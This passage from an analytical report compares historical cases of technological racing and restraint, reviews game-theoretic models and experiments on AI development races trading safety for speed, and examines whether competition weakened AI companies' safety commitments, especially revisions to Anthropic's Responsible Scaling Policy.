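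At that time, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

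A false belief about the Americans may be part of the explanation. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggest American intelligence operatives spread stories of a secret programme that continued after the official one ended. At the least, they contend, Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. Fear of the Americans cannot explain everything, since the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, but the United States apparently led the Soviet Union to compete with an American programme that did not exist.

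The convention did not provide for routine inspections, so Soviet leaders had no reliable way to check whether the Americans had stopped. The Soviet Union was also breaking the treaty itself, which probably made an American violation seem more plausible to its leaders.

This case doesn't fit either side's argument well. One country stopped alone and did not restart. But it still had nuclear weapons to rely on, so it risked little by stopping alone, and its main rival did not follow its example.

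### Where people held back

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Any well-equipped laboratory could have gone ahead and perhaps made an important discovery, yet none is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow.

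Asilomar is good evidence that competitors can stop together, but much weaker evidence that they can stop for good, because the pause lasted only seven months and everyone expected to return to work. The scientists read one another's papers, and most of them depended on public money. The dangers also turned out to be smaller than they had feared. Meanwhile, Soviet weapons scientists were starting to use genetic engineering in secret, so the moratorium restrained researchers who published their results but not everyone who could have used the technique.

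Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted longer. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected somebody to clone a human soon. Dozens of countries banned it, though the United States has no federal ban and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement, claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but never produced evidence, and nobody else has shown that a cloned person exists.

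The temptation to clone humans was probably never great. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a clinic with a comparable failure rate would have faced miscarriages, deformities and lawsuits. Most infertile couples had better options, and a cloned baby gives no state an advantage over another. When there is little to gain, one defector does not necessarily start a race. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo in 2018, when he announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court jailed him, and rival laboratories did not rush to copy him.

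The spread of nuclear weapons is a harder case because the weapons offered a large advantage. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. Some states started weapons programmes but never built a bomb, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

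Outside guarantees or pressure usually helped persuade these states to stop. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their nuclear weapons work. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty subjected non-nuclear members to inspections, which gave each of them some assurance about its neighbours. Kennedy had made his forecast conditional on the failure of efforts such as the test-ban treaty he was seeking, so the lower number does not show that he was too pessimistic. Those efforts may have kept new states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs and went on to build tens of thousands more.

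### Surveys of technologies not pursued

Six cases are not many, and two research projects have looked for more. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, surveys technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He found that states had abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. He also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dropped because of costs and safety worries, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas has elsewhere put his full list at about 160 candidates. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, he calls it an initial primer and says many cases need further analysis.

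Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they did not. When they do hear of an abandoned weapon, they tend to assume it would never have worked. The list is useful mainly for correcting this bias. One of his best examples is "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave it up, even after an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

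But the list mixes very different cases. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because they held back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a sense that petrol engines were more masculine, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. He acknowledges that motives are hard to disentangle and that states held back out of genuine concern about risk, treaties, their standing or public pressure in only a few cases. Those cases matter most for the Hell scenario, but he does not say how many there are. The list also cannot show how often rivals hold back, because nobody has made a comparable count of the times they went ahead.

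AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly fall on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven plausible ones it has not. The three are geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

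*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, concludes that social norms can hold back valuable technology, especially when backed by enforceable rules, and that scientists have unusual influence early on. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. But norms can break suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

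The main weakness in this evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that nobody knows how much of the value any one actor could have captured. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned its maker much more. The three cases show that people can pass up a benefit to society as a whole, but none involves a rival who could conquer or bankrupt the party that held back, so they do not test Dafoe's theory.

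### What separates racing from restraint

Five differences might explain why some rivals raced and others held back: whether they could detect cheating, how much they could gain, how much it cost to enter, how strong the moral revulsion was, and how many actors took part.

| Case | Could others see cheating? | Expected advantage | Cost of entry | Moral revulsion | Actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
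| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Hardly | Decisive | Very high | Limited | Two feared, one racing | United States continued after the German threat had gone |
| Missile gap, about 1960 | Not before satellites | Decisive | Very high | Limited | Two | United States raced while ahead |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | No | Doubtful beside nuclear weapons | Moderate | Strong | Two, one of which had stopped | Soviet Union expanded in secret |
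| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mostly, through publication | Scientific credit | Low | Limited; mainly safety fears | Many laboratories | Seven-month pause |
| Human cloning since 1997 | Partly | Small | Moderate | Strong | Many clinics and laboratories | No verified birth |
| Spread of nuclear weapons since 1963 | Often, through tests and inspections | Large | Very high | Growing | Dozens of states | Nine nuclear-armed states |

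Visibility fits the pattern best, because in all three racing cases at least one side could not see what the other was doing. A government needs to see a rival's work to detect cheating, and also to learn whether it is ahead or racing alone. Proving that something does not exist is harder than detecting it. Groves could not rule out a hidden German factory, and American analysts needed photographs of most of the likely Soviet launch areas before they could say that few missiles were there. This may be harder still with software. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to match it.

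How hard people competed for a technology also depended on how large an advantage they expected from it. This explains why nobody raced to produce the first cloned baby, which promised little advantage. It is a weaker explanation for the Soviet biological weapons programme, since a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little obvious need for anthrax.

The other three differences had unexpected effects. Moral revulsion seems to have led the Soviet Union to hide its programme rather than end it, though it probably did more to deter cloning, which needs willing doctors and patients. High costs kept many countries from developing nuclear weapons and made nuclear factories easier to find, but they did not slow the two richest competitors. The races here had two sides while the cases of restraint involved many parties, even though two parties should find it easier to agree than dozens.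 This is probably because the contests between two great powers also had the largest stakes and the most secrecy.

Six cases that differ in five ways are too few to show which difference explains the outcomes. Hindsight has also shaped the choice of cases. Belfield and Ruhl discuss two mistaken races because they want to warn against such mistakes, and they accept that other sprints were justified. Their examples show that governments can race against absent or weaker rivals, but not how often they do. Cloning and the pause in DNA research became famous partly because restraint held, and it may have held because so little was at stake.

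Both surveys include cautions about applying their lessons to AI. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology had a long, uncertain path to completion with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. AI Impacts argues that blocking most nuclear power stations removes most of the danger, because the danger grows roughly in proportion to their number, but that if a single AI system could threaten everyone, rules as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be enough.

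## How a race trades safety for speed: the formal models

Rivals have sometimes raced and sometimes held back, but hardly anyone recorded how much care a competitor gave up to stay ahead. Economists and game theorists have tried to work this out with mathematical models instead. A model can show which conditions would push careful people into risks they would rather avoid, and whether that result holds when the conditions change, but it can't show how AI companies actually behave.

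### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later ones usually build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, *c*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

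Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so a team does not mind which of them succeeds when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up its whole deficit by taking fewer precautions. It would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Undercutting therefore pays only if

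*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* and still win, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses *s* = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose *s* = 0.6 with the same lead, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If it chose 0.8 in the second case, it would lose, because its rival could win with safety just below 0.5. The rival's expected payoff would then be just below 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win.

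In this model, the leader creates the danger by dropping precautions to make overtaking unattractive. The second team never overtakes, so an observer might be puzzled to see a firm that is comfortably ahead taking large risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, as each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

The overall risk of the race is the average over all possible leads. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At maximum enmity the average risk is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

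The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure capability and safety on a common scale. When the two best teams are equally capable, the model predicts that the leader takes no precautions and that disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. This result is so extreme because the higher score always wins, however small the margin, so even a tiny cut in precautions decides the race.

### What the teams know about each other

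Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was fairly close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

In that version every team chooses the same safety level, *s*. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a high µ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each team wins one time in *n*. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that value is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

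In the remaining version each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Its safety is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams, importance of skill, enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
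| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams have no information. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether it is in a close race, where a small cut in precautions would decide the outcome, or a lopsided one, where the cut would only add risk, so it chooses a moderate level of precaution for both. Once teams can see that they are close, the leader cuts its precautions sharply.

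The last row shows that telling every team everything can make the race safer than leaving each with its private knowledge, so Armstrong and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that more information increases the danger. When enmity is 0.5, a leader who can see a lead of 0.5 can choose complete safety. A leader who knows only its own capability never discovers that it is ahead, and even the most capable team possible goes no higher than 67 per cent safety.

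Extra competitors also have a less predictable effect when teams know only their own capability. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how information affects risk when states race to develop a dangerous military technology. In its model, the more decisive the race, the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. States that learn each other's capabilities can compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they are close. On balance, the paper finds public information less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The race modelled by Armstrong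 and colleagues is maximally decisive, which helps explain why openness often looks harmful in it.

Both models assume that whatever states learn about each other is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so run a greater risk than it would with full information. The Americans who overestimated Soviet missile production would have benefited from better information, regardless of what a model implies about close races.

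### Races that unfold over time

In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses only once, whereas real competitors can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The risk disappears at the top level of knowledge, which gives each state a reason to wait, but its rival may act first.

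In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the race safer when everyone knows everyone's capabilities. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a larger lead depends on the state that is behind. According to the paper's published summary, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close will take the risk, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If it draws level, it can be more patient, so the race becomes less dangerous.

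Stafford and colleagues' more surprising result is that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one worked case, with enmity set at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if it carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, both can hold back while one is ahead. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. This effect is called risk compensation, as when drivers speed up after fitting better brakes. Once a technology is safe enough that everyone deploys it anyway, further safety improvements always help. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, which real governments might not reach.

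*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard not to pursue a dangerous technology by sharing other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than a firm's maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what that research can make safe, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

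Whether firms prefer to race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the extra profit. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race, and safety research moves at half of maximum speed. If both firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by about 5 per cent a year, so racing adds about 5 percentage points. Deciding together, they would prefer the slower pace if racing carried a steady risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. A firm deciding alone has more reason to race, because its progress reduces its rival's profits and it does not count that loss.

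Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot settle into a permanent safe pace. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research favours pacing because the leader doesn't have to wait as long before moving on. But the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety research moves almost as fast as development, so funding more of it does not guarantee pacing.

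### When speed is the better choice

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) replace calculating teams with teams that copy whoever is doing well. This method, taken from evolutionary biology, shows which behaviour would spread through an industry. An unsafe team moves faster than a safe one by a factor *v*, but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up study, restates the main result for races in which the prize is close. When *p* is between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off with safe development. For teams that gain 50 per cent in speed by developing unsafely (*v* = 1.5), that range is 33 to 78 per cent.

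Both limits follow from counting prizes. If everyone is unsafe, races finish *v* times as fast but only a share 1 − *p* of the winners keep the prize, so the group gains from being unsafe when *v*(1 − *p*) is above 1. An individual team has a further reason to be unsafe. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and, on average, half against another unsafe team. A safe team gets half against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. When the two types are equally common, unsafe teams win three times as many prizes, before counting their extra speed and their risk of losing the prize. Safety therefore spreads only once 3*v*(1 − *p*) falls below 1.

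Teams choose safety without any rules when the risk is above the upper limit. When it is below the lower limit, they rightly choose speed, and a regulator who slowed them down would deprive everyone of the benefits of faster progress while preventing too few disasters to make up for it. A regulator who does not know the risk could easily do harm.

But this conclusion depends on how much harm a disaster does. The lower limit is the risk at which getting prizes sooner exactly makes up for losing some of them, so it counts a disaster only as a lost prize. On that assumption, with *v* = 1.5, society would accept up to a one-in-three chance of disaster to get the technology sooner. That might be reasonable if the disaster were a failed product launch, but it is absurd for an accident that kills large numbers of people. For such an accident, the range in which safety needs to be encouraged would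 start at a much lower risk.

### If catastrophe is worse than defeat

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, can be in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses, at no risk, or races, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether pausing is in a state's interest depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning.

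If a catastrophe would do enough harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would do little enough harm, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the two may be in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. A stable pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, and when moderate uncertainty keeps both states from being confident that a sprint would succeed.

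*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, already allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat, though Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as a departure from it. In the earlier model, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so disaster is worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1. If a team thinks it would lose ten times as much from disaster as from defeat, its enmity is 0.1, and a visible lead of only 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Roussel and colleagues add the choice between two fixed policies and uncertainty about who would win.

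The older model is also less reassuring about such teams. Dread of catastrophe greatly reduces the danger, but with enmity at 0.1 and µ = 1, two fully informed teams still face an average risk of nearly 10 per cent because they are sometimes almost level.

The case for a self-interested moratorium also treats a pause as completely safe, which it would not be if others could develop the technology in secret. The 15 per cent figure is an estimate that Roussel and colleagues built from surveys of researchers. Their preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

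### Tests with people

The players in most of these models calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how ordinary people play. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared them if they tied.

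Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only if the player won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe in every round and won had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A player who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who generally like risk would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

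The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were further ahead played Unsafe less often. This effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's opening move, and not significant otherwise. The two researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated with the new predictions fixed in advance.

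The design also limits what the experiment can show about racing. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how carefully people would act without competition. Even a tiny lead could win the whole prize. In a ten-round race under the 60 per cent limit, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-safe opponent would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, at a 6 per cent risk of losing it. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the Hell scenario concerns harm to everyone.

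Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The models did not follow a common policy, and Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how a competent strategist would behave.

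Simulation games are less controlled but have a more realistic setting. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though five at conferences had 20 to 60. In the standard version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. All four teams decide at the same time what research to fund and what policies to pursue, and they can keep some moves secret. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll partly determines whether that AI is safe.

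Several patterns recurred. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Teams spied on one another, and some signed agreements to slow down and then carried on in secret. Blocs formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winning side from deploying its AI. Governments reacted slowly. Good outcomes almost always required the competitors to coordinate.

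These sessions show that people who know the subject find it natural to race in such a setting. They cannot show how likely racing is, because the game's design produces some of the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. Three people who had helped design the game ran all 43 sessions and then drew the lessons from memory, with completed record forms for only 17. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and they may have acted out the race they had read about.

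### What depends on the assumptions

Enmity (*e*) in these models largely measures how much the winner takes. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, *e* is close to 0, and even a competitor with a narrow lead can be careful without losing much. Advocates of racing therefore tend to insist that the prize is decisive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a claim by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that whoever leads in AI first gains compounding advantages nobody can overcome. The paper disputes the idea that speed without safeguards makes a country more secure.

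In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. A tie weakens the motive to cut corners, but it also means more than one system has to be safe. If two teams deploy systems that are each 60 per cent likely to be safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 36 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, so their figures would understate the danger when more than one team deploys.

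All the results about cutting corners depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this condition explicit in a prisoner's dilemma between two economies, where each reduces alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to the bare minimum, provided that alignment slows the growth of capability. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, objected to the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, arguing that a system must be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

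To build this objection into the model, suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* units instead of one. The leader can then maintain a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). Halving *k* has the same effect as doubling the lead, and with a lead of 0.3 at maximum enmity it reduces the risk from 70 to 40 per cent. If careful work doesn't lower a team's score, or raises it, no team skimps on it. That is probably true of work that stops a product from failing in front of customers, but it is less plausible for months of testing against a rare catastrophe, which customers would never notice. The models apply to the second kind of precaution, and we can infer little from them about a company's overall spending on safety.

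When a disaster hits everyone, the second team has no reason to hope that the leader fails. If a failure instead ruined only the team that caused it, and the survivor could then finish safely, the second team could gain by waiting. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it would not undercut the leader's safety level until that level rose above 0.65, compared with 0.3 when the disaster is shared. Firms have less reason to be careful when the harm falls mainly on the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and the two economists point out that firms that also cared about losses to society would find it easier to slow down.

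*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for future benefits, harm to others that a developer ignores, and the contest for the prize. Merging every laboratory into one would end the contest, but the single laboratory might still be impatient and ignore the public's losses, so competition may explain only part of the danger. The paper also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so the number of competitors is still likely to matter.

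Even the newer models often treat safety as outside the players' control. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a rate neither firm can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption for two identical rivals, which it lists as a limitation. If a leader could spend its profits on safety research, it would have another way to use its lead, and rivals might even share the results.

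The advice about secrecy changes most when the race has no finish line. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams run a single race and can respond to what they learn only by taking more or less risk, so they are safer knowing less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible because firms watch each other continuously and each can speed up again if the other does. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a common pace harder to sustain. Publishing what the most advanced internal systems can do would therefore help firms that are trying to hold a common pace, although it could make the leader of a single winner-takes-all race less careful.

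## Whether competition has weakened safety at AI companies

The formal models predict that rivals will cut precautions when a race is close. The leading AI companies are in a close race, and several have published safety policies, so we can compare what they promised with what they did as competition increased.

### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the top score for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus, from the rival company Anthropic, overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

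Counting changes in the leading model exaggerates how often companies overtook each other. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before another OpenAI model, o1, replaced it and led for 98 more, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts every increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. But such small margins are a sign of a close race. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points to 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the uncertainty around each score was several points wide.

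In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader who knows that its lead, Δ, is close to zero takes almost no precautions. Nobody can convert index points or weeks into Δ, but if a gap of 0.3 points counts as a tiny Δ, the model predicts far less safety work than these companies do. The most likely reason is that no release so far has ended the race. A company that loses first place in June may regain it in August, so it has a reason to hurry but not to abandon every precaution. Fudenberg and Koh's race without a finish line describes this situation better.

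Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest stock market flotation in history. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

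### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

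Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix makes three narrower commitments:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
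- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

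None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when a delay may be most needed. The first follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be more cautious when further ahead. The second resembles a strategy for the assurance game, since Anthropic will hold back if it is confident enough that the others are being careful. But Anthropic needs evidence about all of them. If five competitors each independently have a 90 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

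Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, which means it gave up an unconditional promise because it expected competitors to be careless.

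When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its capability thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

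Ambiguous tests, a hostile political climate and an impossible security standard would have been problems even for a company with no competitors, though such a company could have waited until the standard became achievable. Anthropic would not promise to wait because it had competitors, but the safeguards would have been hard to build in any case.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, recalls Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company even if it was later tempted to back out. This is one person's recollection, but the changelog for the 2024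 version also describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it was reasonable to understand the policy as binding.

In April 2026, Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might pause in circumstances the policy's appendix does not cover. The current policy describes this change as mostly a clarification. The wording allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to, so the change did not add the binding promise that some critics wanted.

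In an earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats its next security standard had to protect against. It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later and first applied the standard that month. Anthropic said that such employees made little difference to the risks. This is a serious argument, but the timing suggests that the release date may also have influenced the decision.

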